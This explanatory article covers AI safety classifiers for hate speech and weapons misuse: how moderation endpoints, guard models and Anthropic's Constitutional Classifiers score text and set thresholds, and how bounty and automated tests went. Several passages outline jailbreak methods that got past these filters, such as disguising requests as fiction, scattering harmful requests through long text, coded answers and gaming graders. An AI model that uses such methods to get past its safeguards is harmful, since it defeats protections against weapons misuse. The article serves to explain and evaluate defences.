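# Shared AI filters for hate speech and weapons misuse, and whether separating them would answer the charge of censorship

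## What are input and output classifiers, and why do they serve two purposes?

Companies that run AI chatbots place automated filters around the language model that writes the replies. These filters are classifiers, programs that score how likely a piece of text is to belong to some category, such as hate speech or help with a weapon. An input classifier scores what the user sends, and an output classifier scores what the model writes back. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs such checks on every request to Fable, its most capable public line, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Companies across the industry use the same kind of filter both to enforce rules on offensive content and to block help with weapons that could kill thousands of people.

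A classifier works separately from the chatbot's own refusals. Developers train a chatbot to decline certain requests as part of writing its answer, but a classifier writes nothing to the user. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes additional Claude models, specially prompted or fine-tuned, that run alongside the conversation and each check for one type of harm.

Companies use classifiers as well as safety training because training alone can fail badly against someone who is trying to break it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of models without their production classifiers against a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. On the severe biological prompts, the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 98.2%. OpenAI had built the prompts to defeat its earlier models, so the low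 figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, but it does show how badly trained refusals can fail. The company trains its biology classifiers separately from the model so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompt. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, compare such layered safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another.

### The path of a message

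Suppose a gardener asks a chatbot which parts of the castor-oil plant would poison her dog. The seeds contain ricin, a toxin that people have tried to use as a weapon, so her innocent question is related to a sensitive subject.

Her message first goes through the input check, which may also cover text she didn't type. Anthropic scans everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, and any of it can trigger a block. Some classifiers return only a score. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) describes others that label the prompt safe, controversial or unsafe and name the type of harm. If the result is bad enough, the system blocks the prompt before the model writes anything. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter that rejects prompts scoring above an upper cut-off. If a score falls in an intermediate band, the filter lets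 the model answer and then checks the answer.

The model now produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It may refuse on its own, and the classifiers do not cause that refusal.

The output check can run on the whole reply or as the reply appears. The timing matters because chatbots usually show their text while they are still producing it. OpenAI's moderation service for outside developers returns its scores only when the reply is complete, so a developer who wants to stop a bad answer has to hold it back until then. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built updates its score after every token and cuts the reply off once the score is too high, but the user keeps whatever has already appeared. For higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI monitors the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. If their pattern suggests that harmful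 text is coming, the system pauses the reply while another check examines the content, then resumes or blocks it.

Many systems work in stages because careful checking takes a lot of computation. OpenAI first runs a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation touches on biological and chemical risks or on cybersecurity. Anything it flags goes to a slower reasoning model, which determines which part of the company's threat list, if any, the reply falls under. The fast classifier might well flag the gardener's question because it concerns a toxin, but the slower model should then let it through. Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) sent about 5.5% of traffic on for closer inspection and refused 0.05%. It also used an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the message that prompted it and so can catch an answer that looks harmless on its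 own.

### What happens after a flag

A high score does not by itself decide what the user sees. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy rather than block content automatically, partly because an appropriate refusal can be flagged when it mentions the harmful thing it is refusing. The possible actions range from doing nothing to closing an account.

| Action | What happens | Example |
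|---|---|---|
| Allow | The reply reaches the user unchanged | Most ordinary traffic |
| Add instructions | The system inserts extra guidance into the model's prompt, which changes the answer | Anthropic, for suspected spam or malware |
| Fall back | A less capable model answers instead | Anthropic, for hacking techniques and much of biology |
| Block | The user gets no reply, or the reply stops partway | OpenAI, for high-risk biological and hacking content |
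| Log for review | The exchange goes into a queue for a closer automated check or a human reader | OpenAI, as an option for developers |
| Act on the account | The company warns the user, restricts some capabilities, or suspends or bans the account | OpenAI and Anthropic |

Action against an account can also change how the filters treat its later messages, so two people can send the same sentence and get different treatment. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may temporarily make its detection more sensitive for people who repeatedly break its rules, then relax it after a period of good behaviour. OpenAI can switch Astra to a more cautious refusal policy for accounts it considers high-risk.

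Hiding the action from the user has proved almost as contentious as the action itself. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to quietly lower the quality of answers to users who seemed to be developing frontier language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts the outcry, much of it over the secrecy. Anthropic gave way within days and told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8. A company that has built a filtering system can also use it for other purposes, as in this episode, which had nothing to do with hate speech and little to do with weapons.

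### Scores, thresholds and errors

Each of these actions depends on a threshold, the score above which the system acts. For example, an imaginary classifier for weapons help might score messages from 0 to 1 and act above 0.5. The gardener's question gets 0.55 because it mentions poison and castor beans. A second user, who wants to make a toxin, disguises the request as a scene in a novel and gets 0.45. The system stops the gardener, which is a false positive, and lets the would-be poisoner through, which is a false negative. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would stop both users, and raising it to 0.6 would let both through. Only a better classifier would fix the problem, because no threshold can stop the poisoner and let the gardener through when the gardener's message has the higher score.

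Real false positives can be more obvious mistakes than the invented one. In Fable 5's first week, Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the question alone triggered a switch to a weaker model.

The *Jev* experiment shows the tradeoff between stopping harmful requests and turning away harmless ones. Without a filter, the chatbot answered 349 of 520 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts, and 178 of the 200 unsafe prompts in a trickier test called XSTest. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* reports that the input filter blocked 517 of the AdvBench requests (over 99%) and 181 of the unsafe XSTest prompts (about 90%). It also blocked 24 harmless prompts from the other half of XSTest, which consists of questions that, as *Opir* (2026) puts it, only look unsafe on the surface. The researchers used a keyword search to identify refusals, and it wrongly counted a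 friendly answer about pineapples joining political parties as one.

A score of 0.8 can mean different things in different tools. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found that scores from an older Google tool for rating online comments were based on the assumption that half of all comments are toxic. Researchers who used the tool chose their own thresholds for each study, often without reporting them. OpenAI warns developers that they may need to adjust thresholds based on its scores whenever it upgrades the underlying model. Choosing a threshold is a policy decision because it determines which kind of mistake the system will make more often.

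Some companies deliberately block too many requests rather than too few. Anthropic calls Fable's safeguards intentionally broad. They catch a large share of questions in virology, toxicology and drug design, and the company does not currently recommend the models for professional biology research. Most of those questions presumably come from people with ordinary reasons to ask. Blocking them creates what engineers call a safety margin, which lets fewer dangerous requests through but makes the models less useful to biologists.

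### Two purposes

Content moderation enforces rules about what people may say, or what a model may say to them. It usually covers hate speech, harassment, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI classifies content as hate when it promotes hatred based on race, religion, disability or another protected trait. Hateful content about groups not defined by a protected trait, such as chess players, is classified as harassment. OpenAI's sexual content category excludes sex education. These definitions are judgments about social norms, and they differ among countries, companies and individual users.

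Catastrophic-misuse blocking is meant to keep a model from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or, in some systems, carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The central idea is uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the model beyond what a search engine, library or other available tool would give. Sharma and colleagues set three conditions for significant uplift to a non-expert. The model has to be reliable, because a beginner cannot check its answers. It has to help with the great majority of the questions that come up. And it has to be detailed and specific, because general knowledge is not enough to carry out a laboratory procedure.

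A single leaked answer is seldom catastrophic. OpenAI says it worries less about one response getting past one layer because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting. Its threat model has two levels, a novice pursuing a known pathogen and an expert pursuing a new one.

The two jobs thus involve detecting different things. A racist insult does harm when somebody reads it, and the harm is visible in the text. A method for purifying a toxin can be free of offensive words, and how dangerous it is depends on who is asking, what else they know and how easily they could have found it elsewhere. Much of the relevant science is also dual-use, meaning that a vaccine researcher and a terrorist might ask the same question. The two categories overlap somewhat, because instructions for self-harm are a moderation matter but, as with weapons, the danger lies in what the reader can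 do with them.

One kind of tool can do both jobs because a classifier needs only a written description of what to look for and examples to learn from. Changing the description and the examples turns a detector of slurs into a detector of nerve-agent recipes, though it may not be a good one. Abdelnasser and colleagues use a list of twelve hazard categories from the industry consortium MLCommons. The list includes indiscriminate weapons and hate speech, as well as defamation and copyright, and a model trained on it covers all twelve categories.

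### Where the filters came from

The other reason is that the speech filters came first. In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, released Perspective API, the comment-scoring tool that Hartmann and colleagues studied. It rated text for toxicity, which Jigsaw defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to make people leave a discussion. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and the *New York Times* used it to help manage reader comments. It scored short texts without information about who was speaking or to whom, and in Jigsaw's own early tests it rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the tool's last day. Tools of that generation also suited chatbots poorly. *Opir* cites research in which classifiers trained on social-media posts did much worse on real conversations with an AI.

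OpenAI offered developers of AI products a free moderation endpoint, a hosted service that takes in text and returns scores. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022) lists its concerns as sexual, hateful and violent content and the promotion of self-harm. OpenAI has since replaced that version with one that also handles images. Llama Guard, an openly available guard model, followed in 2023. *Bielik Guard* (2026) credits it with pioneering the use of instruction-following language models to label both prompts and replies under a written list of hazards. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues introduced classifiers built specifically to guard against weapons misuse. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it added protections that it describes as narrowly focused on certain tasks in CBRN weapons development.

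Critics of AI safety give these distinctions little weight and call all the filters censorship. Some people who worry mainly about catastrophe respond that companies should separate the two purposes, so that resentment of speech rules does not spread to efforts to stop a plague. Would separating them weaken the charge of censorship?

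## How does a moderation endpoint or guard model judge a message?

General-purpose filters come in two main designs. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a classifier that learned a fixed set of categories from labelled examples. Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard are language models that take a list of banned content with each request. With some recent guard models, the developer writes that list from scratch and can replace it at any time. The design matters for separating the filters because it determines how hard it is to add, remove or split a category.

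### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

The developer of a homework-help app, for example, can send each message to a moderation endpoint. OpenAI's current version returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no verdict for each of thirteen categories, plus an overall flag if the content looks potentially harmful.

The score measures how confident the model is that the content belongs to the category, not how bad the content is. OpenAI's example is a frame from a war film that scores above 0.8 for violence. The frame does show violence, even though the film may be suitable for the app's users.

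| Subject | Categories | Covers images? |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | harassment; harassment/threatening | No |
| Hate | hate; hate/threatening | No |
| Illegal acts | illicit; illicit/violent | No |
| Self-harm | self-harm; self-harm/intent; self-harm/instructions | Yes |
| Sexual content | sexual; sexual/minors | Only "sexual" |
| Violence | violence; violence/graphic | Yes |

If a developer sends a picture without any text, the service returns 0 for every category that doesn't cover images. A photo of a racist leaflet therefore scores 0 for hate, and a photo of bomb-making instructions scores 0 for illicit advice. A developer who doesn't know this could think the photos had been checked for those categories and found harmless.

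None of the thirteen categories is specific to CBRN weapons. The closest are "illicit", which covers advice on committing illegal acts (OpenAI's example is how to shoplift), and "illicit/violent", which covers such advice when it also refers to violence or getting a weapon. A recipe for nerve gas and tips for buying a pistol illegally would both fall under "illicit/violent", so a developer could not use this score alone to be stricter about nerve gas than about pistols. The definitions also fit some dangerous science badly, since a laboratory procedure for growing a pathogen might mention no crime, violence or weapon. OpenAI has separate biology monitors for its own products.

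The two illicit categories are also relatively new. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) lists the endpoint's eleven categories in late 2023, which are the same as today's without the illicit pair. The endpoint covered hate, threats, sex and self-harm before it had any category for advice on committing crimes.

### How OpenAI taught it the categories

The method goes back to an earlier version of the classifier, which Markov, Zhang and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022). They started with a taxonomy of five subjects: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. It had no weapons category. They divided some subjects by severity, so that a call to kill the members of a group ranked as more severe than a claim that they are dishonest. They allowed neutral mentions of a group, and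 hateful remarks quoted to comment on them.

People used these definitions to label examples, and the classifier learned from those examples without being given the definitions. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes this as the normal way to build a safety classifier, which has to infer the policy from what the labelled examples have in common.

Markov and colleagues struggled to find enough bad examples, because only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. They therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps to choose what people label next. After they masked personal details, the classifier scored a large random batch of user traffic. They then chose some messages at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. This method found as many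 as 22 times more undesired examples in the rare categories.

Where real examples were scarce, the team had the language model GPT-3 write some. One template asked for a forum post about a friend's self-harm and specified the narrator, the writing level and a random word ("camera") so the posts would vary. But when the researchers added twice as many machine-written examples as they had labelled ones, without having people check the labels, the classifier got worse.

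Labelling is also hard to check when a category is rare. An annotator who marked every message as harmless would be right about hateful threats more than 99.9% of the time while catching none. For each category, the auditors therefore rechecked ten examples that annotators had marked as bad and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. The team also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used it to score the other half. Where a model disagreed with the human labels, auditors checked a sample, and if more than 30% of the sample was wrong, people relabelled the whole set.

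Public collections of labelled text were another source, but they tended to contain short passages from places such as Wikipedia and Twitter, while OpenAI's users wrote much longer prompts. To reduce the effect of this mismatch, Markov and colleagues trained a second network, called a critic, to find differences between the classifier's internal representations of public text and of user traffic. They trained the classifier to minimise L_c + λL_d and the critic to maximise L_d, where L_c is the classifier's ordinary error and L_d is the gap that the critic finds. They set λ, the weight on the gap, to 0.01, so the training pushed the classifier only slightly towards ignoring features that merely showed where a text came from.

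The current model dates from September 2024. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes much the same training loop, using user data with identities removed, active learning, expert labels and synthetic text. The model's accuracy varies by category. Outside developers can choose their own thresholds and ignore categories, but only OpenAI can add one. Adding a CBRN category would mean collecting and labelling examples and retraining the model.

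### Llama Guard

Meta built the first Llama Guard, released in December 2023, from a small version of its Llama 2 language model. Inan and colleagues trained the model to answer a standard question about a conversation by generating a word or two of ordinary text.

Meta's *Llama Guard 2* gives the template for that question. To check the gardener's question about the castor-oil plant, a developer's program fills in the template with the role to check (the user), a numbered list of hazard categories and the conversation, which so far is only her question. The template instructs the model to assess only the last user message and to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. If the message is unsafe, the model is to list the codes of the violated categories on the second line.

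Before the model writes anything, it computes a probability for every token that could come first. Suppose it gives "safe" 0.93 and "unsafe" 0.06. It writes "safe", which ends the check, but the developer can also use the 0.06. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* explains that the probability of the first token serves as the score for "unsafe", and that a developer can apply a threshold to this score. With a threshold of 0.05, the system would flag the gardener's message even though the model wrote "safe".

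Once the chatbot has replied, the developer can run the template again with the chatbot as the role to check. A reply that correctly warned her about the seeds should pass, but one that called them harmless should fail, because the Specialized Advice category in the newer versions covers telling people that dangerous objects are safe.

In a sample program on NVIDIA's page for Llama Guard 4, the message "how do I make a bomb?" produces the result "unsafe" followed by "S9", the code for Indiscriminate Weapons. S9 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but among conventional explosives it covers only high-yield ones, such as cluster munitions. The model applies S9 even though the question doesn't specify the kind of bomb, so the boundary between an ordinary crime and a weapon of mass destruction is looser in practice than in the written definition.

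A developer can change the categories because they are part of the prompt. Listing only weapons or only hate turns the model into a filter for that category, without changing its weights (the numbers set by training). Running the model once per category gives a separate score for each, much as OpenAI's endpoint does. Inan and colleagues trained the model to handle different lists. In some training examples, they deleted categories that the conversation didn't violate. In others, they deleted the category that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe", so the model should let a slur pass if hate isn't on the list.

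The training data contained few examples about weapons. Meta's red team, the staff who test its models by attacking them, labelled 13,997 prompts and the replies to them. Of the prompts, 1,750 fell under Violence & Hate and only 166 under Guns & Illegal Weapons, which covered firearms, explosives, biological agents and chemical weapons. The researchers held back a quarter of the data for testing, which would leave roughly 125 weapons prompts for training.

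Later versions rearranged the categories:

| Version | Categories | Mass-casualty weapons | Hate | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | With guns | With violence | Text |
| 2 | 11 | S8 | S9 | Text |
| 3 | 14 | S9 | S10 | Text in eight languages |
| 4 | 14 | S9 | S10 | Text and images |

Version 2 gave hate and mass-casualty weapons separate categories and moved unlicensed guns to Non-Violent Crimes. Version 3 added categories for defamation, elections and the abuse of tools that run code. Meta made version 4 from a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, in which some layers each have sixteen specialised sub-networks and one shared one. It removed the specialised sub-networks and trained the remaining model as a classifier. SecurityWeek reported version 4's release alongside other security tools, and it still appears to be the newest version.

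In Llama Guard, the code S9 meant hate in version 2 and means weapons in versions 3 and 4. If a developer upgraded from version 2 without updating the app's rules, the app would have treated requests for nerve gas as hate speech.

### Weapons and hate, side by side

The two definitions in Llama Guard 4 are short:

| | S9: Indiscriminate Weapons | S10: Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Replies that "enable, encourage, or endorse the creation of indiscriminate weapons" | Replies that "demean or dehumanize people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics" |
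| Coverage | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons | Race, colour, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religion, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity and serious disease |

The hate definition is about how a reply treats people, while the weapons definition, S9, is mostly about what a reply helps someone do. But the words "encourage" and "endorse" make S9 broader than that. An essay arguing that Japan should build nuclear weapons endorses their creation without giving any technical help. Read literally, S9 covers it, although it is an ordinary contribution to a foreign policy debate. In version 2, the same category covered only content that enables the creation of such weapons.

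The later definition of hate is narrower than version 2's because it no longer prohibits content that perpetuates negative stereotypes. Neither change required a new type of classifier. Meta revised a few lines of text and trained the next model to match.

The newer wording comes from MLCommons, the industry consortium that produced the list of hazards. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out its full standard, which supports a benchmark for grading chatbots. A test sends a chatbot 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve hazards, and a panel of language models judges the replies. Meta worked from an earlier draft with thirteen hazards, including a separate category for elections. The published standard treats voting questions as a type of specialised advice.

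MLCommons sorts its hazards into three groups. Indiscriminate weapons are a physical hazard, along with violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation and suicide. Hate is a nonphysical hazard, along with defamation, privacy, nonviolent crime and intellectual property. Sexual content and specialised advice are contextual hazards, which a company can leave out if they don't matter for its product. Weapons and hate are in different groups, but MLCommons considers both part of the minimum for every chatbot everywhere.

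The standard gives human annotators guidance that Llama Guard's short definitions leave out. A chatbot may describe weapons of mass destruction and repeat common knowledge, as a search engine would. It may not supply obscure or secret information, or turn scattered public facts into a plan of action. This limit is close to the idea of uplift. On hate, a chatbot may discuss hateful views for educational purposes or have a fictional character express them. It may also demean people for their profession, politics or criminal record.

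Ghosh and colleagues asked annotators only whether a reply was unacceptable under any category, not which rule it had broken. This sensibly saves work when building a benchmark, but such labels would not help anyone build a filter for weapons alone.

MLCommons made the list for a benchmark that concerns "AI product safety", meaning near-term hazards from users or to users, as Peter Mattson of MLCommons told AIwire in *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). The list includes libel and copyright as well as anthrax because companies that sell chatbots have reason to worry about all three.

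### Filters that take in the policy at run time

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, checks content against a written policy supplied with each request instead of a standard list of categories. It works through the policy step by step before giving a verdict. Developers can download it in two sizes and run it themselves. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which gpt-oss-safeguard is modelled, by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts who had applied a policy to the same content.

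OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy have four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and a few borderline examples. A length of about 400 to 600 tokens seems to work best. The guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", which make the verdicts less predictable. The developer chooses the form of the answer, from a bare 0 or 1 to a category code with a short explanation.

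Suppose a developer gives the model a hate-speech policy and two messages, an insult aimed at a religious group and a request for help purifying a toxin. The insult should get a 1 and the toxin request a 0. If the developer swaps in a weapons policy, the answers should reverse, even though the model's weights are the same. The model could also apply a policy on fake product reviews or cheating in video games, both of which OpenAI suggests as uses. In March 2026, OpenAI published a set of teen-safety policies for the model as prompts (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026), so anyone already running it needed only the new text.

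Replacing the policy doesn't give the model any new knowledge. Someone with an ordinary education can recognise most insults, but it may take a chemist to recognise a step in making a toxin. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) states that the company trained the models without any additional biological or cybersecurity data. Applying a weapons policy would therefore depend on the scientific knowledge already in the underlying model.

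Developers can put several policies in one prompt, but the user guide reports "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy" as policies are added. In OpenAI's internal test, which counted an answer as correct only if the model was right under every policy, the larger model scored 46.3% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. Even a model that is accurate on each policy can score low on such a test. With ten policies, a model that was right about each one 93% of the time would be right about all ten only 48% of the time, if its errors were independent. Still, a developer who cares most about one kind of harm has a technical reason to check for it separately.

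OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform this approach, particularly for complex risks. Reasoning is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some of the company's product launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total. The written reasoning can also include rules that aren't in the policy, so a user who asked why the filter had blocked a message might get a false explanation.

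*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea but isn't tied to one model. It stores policy documents in a searchable database and retrieves the passages closest in meaning to the reply it is checking. One language model, the attacker, produces arguments that the reply breaks the rules or could lead to real harm. Another, the defender, produces counterarguments based on exemptions and practical obstacles, such as the expertise a user would need. After one or two rounds, a judge model scores the reply from 1 to 3 for breaking the rules and from 1 to 3 for practical danger. A total of 3 or less is safe, 4 is borderline, and 5 or 6 is unsafe.

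This scoring gives more weight to harm that depends on what a reader can do with the text, even when the written policy gives hate and weapons equal status. A racist joke might score 3 for breaking the rules but 1 for practical danger, which makes it only borderline. Detailed help with a nerve agent could score 3 on both and be clearly unsafe.

To test a change of policy, the researchers replaced the MLCommons rules with Wikipedia's vandalism policy and ran the system on 100 edits, half of them vandalism. It classified 90% correctly without retraining. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model also got 90%, and the ordinary model OpenAI built it from got 86%. The swap worked, but the courtroom procedure classified only four more edits correctly than the ordinary model, which had presumably already learned roughly what vandalism looks like. Suleymanov and colleagues warn that a system that strictly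 follows its policy could produce "automated over-censorship" if the policy is vague or too broad.

### Politically sensitive topics

Some developers have already added politics to the list. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a design much like Llama Guard's. The prompt contains the policy and the conversation, and the model writes a verdict and a category. Weapons come under "Violent", and hate speech comes under "Unethical Acts", which also includes insults, defamation and extremism. A separate category covers "Politically Sensitive Topics".

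On paper, that category is fairly narrow. It covers deliberate, demonstrably false claims about government actions, historical events or public figures that could deceive or harm the public. Alibaba's researchers tested it on 1,412 Chinese prompts of their own, 862 of which they considered harmful. They used F1, a score out of 100 that combines how many harmful messages a filter catches with how many of its flags are correct. The largest Qwen3Guard model scored 88.6 and Llama Guard 4 scored 18.9. Meta never gave Llama Guard a category for politically sensitive speech, so the gap shows how much a filter's score depends on whose rules the test uses.

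Qwen3Guard can also label a message "controversial" when its safety depends on the setting. The researchers trained models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples and applied this label to messages the models disagreed on. A developer can choose a strict mode, which treats controversial messages as unsafe, or a loose mode, which lets them through. On the political prompts, the largest model's score fell from 88.6 in strict mode to 72.3 in loose mode, so many of those prompts must have been labeled controversial.

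In practice, the strict mode seems to flag more than the definition describes. *TWGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model adapted to Taiwan, examined 21 harmless Taiwanese messages that Qwen3Guard had flagged. The sample is small, but 18 of the messages concerned politics, and many of those were general discussions of public figures with no sign of harmful or manipulative intent. This is probably because Qwen3Guard learned to apply its policy from 1.19 million training examples, many labelled by other Qwen models, and those labels may be stricter than the written rule.

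The MLCommons standard allows a chatbot to demean people for their politics, but *SingGuard* (2026) treats insults and malicious caricatures aimed at political leaders as violations. Its list of politically sensitive content also includes advocacy aimed at fundamentally changing a political system, illegal protests, and distorted accounts of sensitive historical events. The same taxonomy covers cruelty to animals and attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions.

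## How do the classifiers aimed at weapons work?

General-purpose filters cover weapons as one of many harms. Anthropic and OpenAI also run classifiers that cover only catastrophic misuse, and both companies pay people to try to bypass them.

Sharma and colleagues introduced Anthropic's version, Constitutional Classifiers, in January 2025. The classifiers mainly target the universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every harmful question in a subject. Someone trying to make a nerve agent would have many questions, and finding a new trick for each would take skill and patience that a beginner probably lacks. A universal jailbreak would effectively remove the model's safeguards.

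### Turning rules into examples

The method starts with a classifier constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic gives the example that the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes naming common medications, explaining the properties of household chemicals and teaching high-school chemistry. The restricted list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production.

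Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted categories essential for limiting needless refusals. A classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry might learn to treat all chemistry as dangerous.

A language model then turns the rules into training examples. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, which was trained to be useful but never trained to refuse, because an ordinary chatbot would decline much of the work. The model writes requests that cover both lists, then writes harmless and harmful replies. Another model removes any refusals.

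Next, the researchers use software to make more examples from the ones they have. It translates and paraphrases them, changes the instructions that come before the conversation, and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. The gardener's question about the castor-oil plant might appear in Portuguese, in stiff legal English and as part of a role-play. Every version would count as harmless because the meaning hasn't changed, so the classifier should learn to ignore differences in language, style and framing.

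The helpful-only model also receives descriptions of known jailbreaks and generates new ones, including some that unfold over a long conversation. Finally, the researchers add a large pool of harmless requests they collected from contractors rather than Claude's users.

Anthropic says it can adapt the technique to any topic, which would presumably include hate speech. But writing the rules requires knowing what is dangerous, and in some fields a company can't easily find out. In 2025 Anthropic built a classifier for nuclear-weapons questions with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the country's warheads. Much of the knowledge needed to tell a worrying nuclear question from a student's is secret, so a company has good reason to want the government's help.

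### Scoring an unfinished reply

The two classifiers are language models fine-tuned on the training examples. The input classifier works much like Llama Guard, but it also learns to block attempts to set up a code between the user and the chatbot, because the output classifier might not recognise a coded reply as harmful.

The output classifier has a harder job because it has to judge text that isn't finished. Its training labels apply to complete replies, but a dangerous reply might begin with a harmless paragraph about laboratory safety. Sharma and colleagues added a small layer to the language model that estimates, after each token, the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. Training minimises this quantity:

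L = λ·L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p_t)

Here y is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p_t is the classifier's estimate of y after token t. The penalty L_BCE grows as p_t moves away from y, and it is summed over every token. L_NTP is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly. Including it keeps the classifier from fitting the labels too closely, and λ sets its weight.

In use, one score above the threshold ends the reply, and a later, lower score can't restore it. The researchers therefore changed p_t gradually during training, from the current estimate to the highest estimate so far. Suppose the estimates for a harmless reply are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Late in training, the third counts as 0.7, so the false alarm at the second token also increases the penalty at every later token. They found that this improved performance, but that training was more stable if it began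 with the simpler method.

### Three tests of the first system

Anthropic tested the classifiers in three ways, and the results are easy to mix up because each test used a different set-up.

| | Prototype | Later version | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active participants | Automated attacks | 339 participants |
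| Effort | Over 3,000 hours | 10,000 prompts | About 3,700 hours |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | 4.4% of attacks succeeded | One universal jailbreak |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | Refusals up 0.38 percentage points | – |

The prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of its forbidden questions. A language model compared each answer with an unguarded model's, and an answer with at least half as much detail counted as a success. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417.

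None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the best participant got six answers across all their reports. One report initially seemed to contain all ten, but this was due to a bug that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the reply.

The most successful attackers mostly exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it sounded innocent, and others got the model to write answers so long that their length earned points. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers would have been much less useful than their scores suggest.

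The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for Anthropic to sell it. A filter that blocks that much will also stop many attacks, so the 3,000 hours of testing may not show how well a sellable filter would work.

The later version was much more practical. The researchers built smaller classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, expanded the list of permitted content and adjusted the thresholds. They tested this version with machine-generated attacks instead of paying people to attack it. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%.

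The 0.38-point figure applies only to rules about chemical weapons. When the researchers used the improved method with the prototype's CBRN rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74% of traffic. Covering more kinds of weapons may therefore flag noticeably more harmless traffic. Even with the chemical rules, the extra refusals were more common among questions about chemistry, so an average over all users understates the effect on chemists.

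For the public demonstration, Anthropic invited anyone to spend a week in February 2025 trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants succeeded in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

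The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned from an automatic grader when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in ordinary use it could have investigated the accounts that kept triggering them and fixed the weakness.

Even a leaky filter may be useful if a weapon takes many steps to make. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. With ten steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and the researchers offer it only as an illustration. I'd

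 better try again, a real attacker might think after a poor answer, and repeated attempts would raise the odds at every step.

### The 2026 successor

Further testing at Anthropic found a weakness in the original design, which checked the user's message and the model's reply separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two kinds of attack that exploited it. In one, attackers scattered a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking text. In the other, they had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only when read with the question.

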